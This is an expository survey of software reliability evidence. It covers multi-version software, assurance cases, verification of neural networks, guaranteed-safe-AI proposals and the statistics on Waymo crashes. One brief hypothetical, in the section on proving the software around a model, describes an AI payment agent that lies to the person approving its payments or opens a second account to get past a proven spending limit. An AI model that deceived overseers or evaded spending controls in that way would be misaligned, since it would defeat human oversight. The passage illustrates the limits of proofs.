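Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each version has a 10% chance of failing on any one of these, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then has an average pfd of 1 in 1,000, but two versions both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. This happens even if the teams don't copy from each other, because a failure by one version is a sign that the demand is difficult, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

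The second version still makes the system ten times as reliable in this example. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think that critics of multi-version software have been too negative. They note that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software had apparently never had a critical failure, despite an enormous amount of flying. But nobody can work out a particular system's pfd by multiplying the pfds of its versions.

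Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in the method because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. However, versions written by the same model may well tend to fail on the same demands.

### A possibly perfect second channel

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Suppose the reactor has two channels, either of which can shut it down. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure. Littlewood and Rushby multiply A's pfd, pA, by the probability pB that B is not perfect.

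The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, so it doesn't depend on which demand comes next. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail but doesn't make B any more likely to be imperfect. If we know pA and pB, the chance that the system fails on a random demand is therefore at most

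pA × pB.

The bound is cautious because it assumes that if B is imperfect, it fails whenever A does. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. With the same pfd for A, the chance that B is imperfect would have to be no more than 1 in 10,000 for this bound to meet the requirement of 1 in 10 million for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

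Assessors don't know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a shared misunderstanding has made both channels useless, the system's chance of failing is at least 1 in 100,000, however small the product of pA and pB. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can allow for such links by estimating three numbers. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue this work in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*.

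### Where priors come from

All these methods need a justifiable prior. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of evidence for such a prior and found that they give weak support to claims of ultra-high reliability.

One source of prior evidence is experience with similar products or with the same development process. Even a perfect record is usually short, and it may not apply to the new product. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out the pilot's commands in flight, and point out that nobody has a measure of similarity that could answer the question.

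Simplicity is another source of prior evidence. Engineers in other fields build trust by keeping designs simple and changing proven ones gradually. These practices give less confidence in software, where a small change can have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none for which this was yet possible. Verified software has improved since, but few verified systems yet have records long enough to support a precise prior.

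They also expected little from combining sources of evidence. Suppose a process has produced 20 ultra-reliable flight control programs out of 20, which gives the next one about a 95% chance of being ultra-reliable. That program then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. If we assume the worst about the remaining 5%, the expected failure rate is about one in 58,000 hours, roughly 17,000 times the limit of one failure in a billion hours. Reaching the limit would take another 17 million hours without a failure. A 95% prior would be very useful for the shutdown program, because its required pfd is far less demanding.

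### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that the shutdown program has a pfd below 1 in 10,000, and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a proof, a test report or a review. Many industries require one before anyone may operate a hazardous system.

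A case may have two "legs", for instance one based on testing and one on proof. If the legs were independent and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. But both legs usually rely on the same specification. Verifiers prove that the program meets it, and testers use it to decide which outputs are right. If the specification has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats both legs, the chance that both are wrong is at least 1%.

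In a model by Littlewood and Wright that Rushby describes, passing harder tests can sometimes make the assessor less confident in the oracle instead of more confident in the program. This effect disappears if the proof supports the claim that the program is perfect. Salako and Zhao later found something similar with clustered tests.

It is also easy to make mistakes when moving from one claim to another, because evidence for a strong claim about a program needn't support every weaker claim that follows from it. In Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but doesn't make it any more likely to be red.

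There is no agreed way to score a whole case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. It also cites several rival methods. *CUBICS* (2026) combines subjective logic with Bayesian estimates of how likely a system is to fail in each kind of situation. These methods make the assessor's judgements explicit but still depend on them.

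### Process standards and direct evidence

Many standards mainly require developers to follow approved practices. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson argues that developers should instead have to show that their particular system has the properties that matter. Jackson's examples of practice-based standards include DO-178B, which requires a costly form of test coverage that studies had not shown to be beneficial, and the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme. Microsoft spent heavily on Common Criteria certification, although its own security measures were cheaper and more effective. In Panama in 2001, patients died from radiation overdoses given by a machine that US regulators had certified.

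Jackson wants developers to supply a "dependability case" that is auditable, complete and sound. An outside expert should be able to check it with much less effort than it took to write. It should state every assumption it doesn't justify, and it shouldn't claim full correctness based on a limited set of tests.

The properties should also be about the real world rather than the software's inputs. An Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 had software to stop the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air. The software allowed reverse thrust only if the wheels were turning. On the wet runway, the aircraft slid without its wheels turning and ran off the end. A valid proof that the software met this requirement would not have prevented the accident. Jackson thinks that if the requirement had been about whether the aircraft was on the ground, someone might have questioned the assumption that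 an aircraft on the ground always has turning wheels.

The airliner record that Daniels and Tudor cite is some evidence for process standards, though it can't show how much the standard contributed. Jackson complains that the software industry collects almost no data on the causes and effects of failures. This makes it as hard to show that systems with dependability cases have fewer accidents as it is to show that approved practices work.

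## What can be proved about neural networks

The code that runs a neural network is short, and proving things about it is fairly easy. It multiplies numbers, adds them up, replaces negative results with zero and repeats this for each layer. But proving that the code does this arithmetic correctly establishes almost nothing about how the network behaves, because its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers the code multiplies by. VGG16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and large language models have many billions. A training procedure, rather than a person, set each one, adjusting them all until the network gave mostly right answers on its training examples.

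The summing loop had an invariant because its programmer had a reason to think the loop would work. A neural network has no such reasoning behind it for a prover to recover. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) compares a deep network to a huge tangle of if-then-else statements that no person would have written.

The specification is a bigger problem. To prove that a car's camera system recognises pedestrians, an engineer would need a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Anyone who had this formula could use it instead of the network. Honesty is even harder to specify, since the formula would have to refer both to what is true and to what the model takes to be true. Wing notes that some desirable properties may never have a formal definition, and that others, such as fairness, have several reasonable definitions that conflict.

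A proof also needs an assumption about the inputs. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and how a pedestrian detector handles those doesn't matter. Wing therefore wants theorems about a model to state which data they cover, but sees a risk of circularity, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. A proof requires an explicit description of the data, while testers can draw inputs from real use instead. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) adds that verifiers of AI have to deal with environments that were unknown when the system was designed.

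### Local robustness

Most proofs about networks are about a property that avoids these difficulties. A network is locally robust at an input if no small change to that input changes its answer. If x₀ is an image, f(x₀) is the network's answer and ε is the largest change allowed to any one colour value, the property is

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

This property can be stated without defining a pedestrian, but networks often lack it. Wing cites an experiment in which adding noise to a picture of a harmless skin lesion made a classifier label it malignant.

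Testing every case is impossible even for tiny images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values. If each can rise or fall by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, there are 5^3072 possible images, or about 10^2147.

However, local robustness is a weak property. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The property also doesn't cover larger changes, such as the graffiti that made another classifier miss a stop sign. Which changes a network should ignore also depends on its task. In Wing's example, a system that detects cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects new cars at a factory shouldn't.

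### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

The simplest way to prove local robustness is to track the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. This is abstract interpretation with ranges. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The network answers "yes" if y is positive. At x = 1, y is 1.5, so the answer is yes. Suppose first that x may change by up to 0.5. Then h₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. So y is at least 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer is always yes.

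Now let x change by up to 1, so that it lies between 0 and 2. The range for h₁ is 0 to 2 and the range for h₂ is 0 to 1, so the bounds on y are −0.5 and 2.5. The proof fails, although y stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x = 0, with the largest h₂, which needs x = 2. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x, and here that makes the range of y three times too wide. If every layer widened the range by the same factor, it would be about 59,000 times too wide after ten layers.

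Better tools bound each neuron by straight lines in x instead of by fixed numbers. When x is between 0 and 2, h₁ equals x and h₂ is at most x/2. So y is at least x − x/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

Linear bounds also become too loose in larger networks, and then the tool splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Here it could consider x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 separately. In the first case, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 0, so y is at least 0.5. In the second, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is also at least 0.5. After the split, even plain intervals are enough to prove the bound. The tool computes bounds for each case, drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

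### How hard the problem is

Each split settles whether one neuron is on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 cases, about 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one or proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

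Neural networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and a puzzle requires "a or b or not c". The neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if they break this rule and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the outputs of one such neuron per rule outputs 0 only for a solution to the whole puzzle. So a fast way to prove that a network's output is always above 0 would also be a fast way to prove that a puzzle has no solution.

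This result is about the worst case. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, each with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven competing tools solved all of them.

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Because the inputs have clear meanings, engineers could write real specifications, such as which advice a network must not give when the other aircraft is in a certain position. Some of the original proofs took days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in this set within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

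### What the competitions show

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The winner in both 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved about 95% of the problems in the main track in 2025. In 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 out of 3,373, or 94%. The problems change each year, so the small drop doesn't mean that the tool got worse. These are some of its results from 2026:

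| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves little to search. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG16, but they multiply values that all depend on the input, which makes their outputs harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, also left out those that simple methods could settle. Language models are transformers too, and one with 100 billion parameters would be more than a million times the size of these vision transformers.

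The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to language models. One of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box that contains several paraphrases of one question. In 2026 it did not for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. When it does, the proof still doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

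Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in any colour value would alter the answer. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 35%.

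These percentages combine proof with testing. Each proof is about one image, and the 10,000 test images are a sample. The percentages support a claim about future images only if those images come from the same source as the sample.

### Mistakes by the verifiers

The tools sometimes get the answer wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Despite this penalty, the fourth-placed tool in 2026, NeuralSAT, had 94 answers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one.

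Some mistakes by verification tools are hard to detect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the competition's winner. But the α,β-CROWN team had chosen these problems partly because attacks on them had failed, so a tool that always answered "proved" might also get a perfect score. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score here.

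Most proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and different hardware rounds differently. In 2025 a tool called NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 problems by claiming proofs for 190 of the 200. When the organisers checked other tools' counterexamples with an allowed error of one in a million, 19 of those claims counted as wrong and NNV came last. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) argues that in safety-critical systems, engineers must also prove the network's software correct, including its rounding.

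The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. This test result is good evidence that Vibecheck is correct, but it isn't a proof. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody would have to trust the tool.

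### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to get guarantees for much larger networks without looking inside them. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this "smoothed" classifier, not the original network.

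Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the answer "cat" on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies. Moving the original image a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap a great deal, so the fraction of cats can't fall very far. If the image moves a distance d, the fraction is still at least

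Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. "Cat" remains the most common answer as long as the fraction is above one half, which is true for any d smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling. If the network classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies as cats, the zero-failure rule gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.993%, which makes R about 3.8σ. The usual problems with testing hardly arise here, because the testers choose the noise, so they know its distribution exactly and can make the samples independent, and the oracle only has to compare two answers. But sampling has diminishing returns, and even if the network classified all of a million copies as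 cats, R would increase by only 14%.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a set of full-sized photographs in 1,000 categories. The smoothed classifier was correct and provably robust within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which each run from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, each value can change by only about a third of one brightness step.

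### Proofs based on how a network works

By contrast, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, first worked out how a network computes its answers and then used that explanation to prove how accurate the network is. The explanation gives the prover something like a programmer's reasons for thinking a program works.

The networks were very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 16.8 million possible lists, so running the network on all of them is a valid proof. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy whatever it attends to. A prover who can show that larger numbers always get enough attention and that the copying works doesn't need to try every list.

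The team wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to 151 networks. The shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound on its accuracy. The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. For example, an explanation might leave out 10,000 errors of 0.001 each. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and add up to around 0.1. But a proof that has no information about them must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10.

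Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) had some success with a harder task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their networks had learned the multiplication table of a group, whose axioms appeared earlier. The proof ran about three times faster than checking every case, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations had sounded plausible but gave no useful guarantee. Attempting a proof is therefore a good way to find out whether an explanation is complete.

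Nobody has an explanation of a large model that is anywhere near complete enough. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team would move towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One promising method is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A partial explanation can help a monitor catch bad behaviour, but it is much less useful in a proof, which must cover the worst case for everything unexplained.

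### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a bound on the probability of harm.

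A talk from the Topos Institute (2025) gives a small example in which a neural network steers a car in a crosswind. The road extends 3 metres either side of its centre line. Let p be the car's distance from the line, v its sideways speed and w the push of the wind. In each step, w changes by at most 1, and the car moves by v plus the new w. A sensor then measures the car's position to within 0.25, and the network adds its output to v. These rules are the world model, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

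The proof needs one fact about the network, which a network verifier can check. If x is the latest sensor reading, y is the one before and neither is more than 3.25 from zero, the output must differ from y − 2x by less than 1.25. The rest is ordinary induction, with the invariant that p + v + w is less than 2 from zero. Since the wind changes by at most 1, the next position is less than 3 from the line, so the car is still on the road. After the network has acted, everything in the new p + v + w cancels except the network's deviation and the sensor errors, which total less than 1.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 2, so the invariant still holds.

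The power grid is a more realistic case. VNN-COMP includes networks that predict good settings for a grid, with properties such as keeping the flow on each line within its limits. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 68 of these 69 problems, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The world model comes from physics, and engineers already know the limits. A verifier could also check each plan an AI system produces and reject any it can't prove safe, so nobody would need to prove anything about the network itself.

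Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification won't work for the threats people worry about most. Proofs are about symbols, so the most anyone can prove is that a rough model of the world behaves well. The worst threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new stretch of DNA could never harm anyone, for example, we would need a far better model of human biology than any that exists. We would also need detailed data about the current state of the world. Dickson doubted that AI would help with the modeling and data soon enough, and pointed out that people would have to keep inspecting the hardware to make sure a proof still applied to it.

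The first objection is the same as Fetzer's, and would apply equally to the models engineers use for bridges and aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues also don't require an exact prediction. A world model can include a range of possibilities, as the car example does for the wind, and a verifier can give a probability instead of a certainty. Even so, if there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall risk could still be about 1%, however low a risk the verifier proves.

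The objection about complexity is harder to answer. Making a model more cautious eventually makes it useless, just as an analyser that keeps too little information raises too many false alarms. A model of human beings that allows for every possible reaction to a sentence would rule out everything a chatbot could say. So the proposal looks promising for power grids and other systems that engineers already understand well, but much less so for an AI system that talks to people or does open-ended research. AI systems have now written millions of lines of proofs about ordinary programs, so Dickson's doubts about help from AI look weaker than they did in 2024, at least for writing proofs, though AI hasn't made the world any easier to model.

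Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. It originally planned to develop mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them and try out the results in areas such as energy. In 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the AI part and shifted its effort towards the tools, partly because general-purpose AI models were improving quickly.

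### Proving the software around a model

An AI system also contains a lot of ordinary software, and the methods for ordinary programs work on that. The seL4 theorem, for instance, holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, so a language model that controls one of them still can't change data without permission. A developer could also prove that an AI agent's payment software never sends more than £100 a day without a person's approval.

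The proof covers only the spending limit, so it would be a mistake to call such an agent "verified". The agent could still spend its £100 on the wrong thing every day, or lie to the person who approves larger payments. Tests are needed to assess how it behaves within the limit. If the developer forgot that the agent can open a second account, the proof would still be valid, but the agent could spend £200.

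## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

Nobody has defined safe driving mathematically, so nobody can prove that a car's software drives safely. The case that a driverless car is safe rests mostly on its driving record. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver, which provides plenty of evidence about injuries but little about deaths.

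### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. US traffic crashes had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If we treat each mile as a test, the zero-failure rule requires

3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death for 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

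Real driverless cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so the test distance needed to show that they are safer than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. For cars with a death rate 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of showing the improvement, and 11 billion miles an 80% chance. The fleet in their calculation would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe before they went on sale.

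Billions of miles are needed only to show small improvements over human drivers. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, points out that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For a car ten times as safe as human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 70 million miles, which is too low because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million. With exact probabilities, a car that is 80% safer than human drivers has an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two deaths in 578 million miles.

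Waymo's fleet is also much larger than the 100 cars Kalra and Paddock imagined. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a web page for lawyers and people affected by such incidents, gives the fleet's total in June 2025 as 96 million miles. The fleet therefore drove about 175 million miles in the following year, eight times as many as 100 cars could. But Waymo was already carrying paying passengers, so most of this evidence came too late to inform the decision to carry them.

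### The evidence on injuries

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same distance on similar streets. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. Over the whole distance, that is about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. Allowing for chance, the long-run average for Waymo's cars over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 157 to 212 crashes. Even at the top of that range, the human estimate would have to be nearly five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

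The figures for crashes with a serious injury or a death are even better. There were 55 fewer than expected, a 95% reduction, which implies 3 crashes instead of 58. Although 3 is a small number, chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, according to Waymo's report to regulators (reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). The SUV's driver was seriously hurt. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* examined 41 crashes over six months that involved a driving mistake and judged that Waymo's software was clearly not at fault in a large majority.

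### The evidence on deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It has had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless it is still waiting for a police report on another. Humanoid Liability dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. If that crash is among the three, Waymo had between one and three fatal crashes by June 2026.

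At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. If each fatal crash killed one person, the comparison looks like this:

| Deaths in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 275 million |
| 1 | 21% | 435 million |
| 2 | 43% | 578 million |
| 3 | 66% | 711 million |

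If Waymo's cars were no safer than the average driver, there would be about a one in five chance of at most one death by now. If Waymo had cut deaths by 95%, as it did for serious injuries and deaths combined, there would still be a 14% chance of at least one. So we can't tell from this record whether the cars are twenty times as safe as a human driver or no safer.

It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Even a perfect driver might not have prevented this. If such deaths count, even a perfect car will eventually have some on its record. If they don't, someone has to judge who was at fault, and the figures for human drivers have to be adjusted in the same way.

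### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used conservative Bayesian inference to include what an assessor believed about the car before road testing.

In one example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. The worst case puts the other 10% on a rate just above the human one. A car that bad would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so after that distance the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is

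0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 95%.

That is a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock required. But an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, much more than they required.

If a single death occurs, the theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million for the assessor with 90% confidence. The assessor said only that the good car's death rate was *at most* a hundredth of the human rate, so in the worst case it is almost zero. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, which makes one very strong evidence that the car is bad.

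This is too harsh if the count includes deaths that no car could prevent, because then even the best car has a death rate well above zero. An assessor who can justify a higher minimum rate will need fewer miles. The analysis is still useful because it makes people state such assumptions, which a simple mile count leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the neural networks, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. They say that justifying a prior strong enough for the safety levels people want is still an unsolved problem. In a December 2025 message to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing list, one of Zhao's co-authors wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

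Waymo can now base a prior on evidence that nobody had in 2019. Its low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate more plausible, since many of the same mistakes cause both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's simulator, and reconstructed human crashes can't reveal kinds of crash that human drivers don't have.

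### Safer than which drivers?

The 82% depends on the human benchmark of 3.77 as much as on Waymo's rate of 0.67. Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles is 0.77 per million, only slightly above Waymo's rate. The units differ a little, since the national rate counts injured people and the benchmark counts vehicles in injury crashes. But most of the gap between 0.77 and 3.77 probably comes from where people drive. The national rate includes freeways and quiet roads, while the benchmark covers busy city streets and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

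Waymo's choice is the fairer one, and the figures for individual cities support it:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | People | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

The human rate varies more than threefold between cities and Waymo's much less, so a national average would mislead in almost any of them.

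The human figure also includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Whether Waymo passes the test for deaths can depend on which human death rate it is compared with. If the right rate for Waymo's streets were twice the national one, cars no safer than people would have only a 2% chance of at most one death in 271 million miles, and Waymo would pass. A stricter comparison would use only sober drivers. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. If removing drunk drivers cut the human death rate by 41%, Waymo would need about 470 million miles without a death to pass.

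Nearly all of these figures come from Waymo itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did a separate study, and its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

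Waymo is less careful in its publicity than on its data page. Waymo (2026) wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, but 841 is an estimate of crashes avoided, and it falls to about 510 without the allowance for unreported crashes.

### New software and new places

Waymo's total includes miles driven by every version of its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that road tests support a claim about a program only if the same version did the driving. Waymo replies that studies of earlier safety technology also combined versions, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it. The combined record is therefore better evidence about how well Waymo develops software than about the version on the road today.

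This matters less for injuries than for deaths. Over the 3.4 million or so miles that Waymo averaged each week last year, human drivers would have about 13 injury crashes and Waymo about two. If an update made the whole fleet as dangerous as human drivers, the crash reports would probably show it within a week or two. But one version would have to drive for about 19 months without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers when it comes to deaths, and Waymo would almost certainly have replaced it by then.

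Past improvement doesn't guarantee that the latest update is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often Waymo's test drivers had to take over. The models gave useful forecasts, but they couldn't detect that the latest change had made things worse until new failures occurred.

Whether the results apply to other cities depends on how similar the cities are. Waymo's injury rate was fairly steady across the five areas in its analysis, which is some reason to expect a similar rate elsewhere. But none of those areas gets much snow, so we can learn almost nothing from the data about driving in a northern winter. Local rules and habits can also cause trouble in a city where Waymo already operates. Humanoid Liability reports that repeated violations around school buses in Austin led to a software recall in December 2025, although Waymo has one of its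 lowest injury rates there.

### Freeways and construction zones

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too little for a separate analysis. But it was carrying passengers on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. The department called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A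 Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt of the year.

A construction closure changes the road from one day to the next, and a mistake at freeway speed leaves less time to recover. The 271 million miles on city streets were not a sample of these conditions, so they couldn't show how the cars would handle them.

Waymo had also tried to repair the problem. Similar incidents on 18 May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, but cars entered construction zones again. As with the shutdown program, a repaired program needs new tests that include the conditions in which the old one failed.

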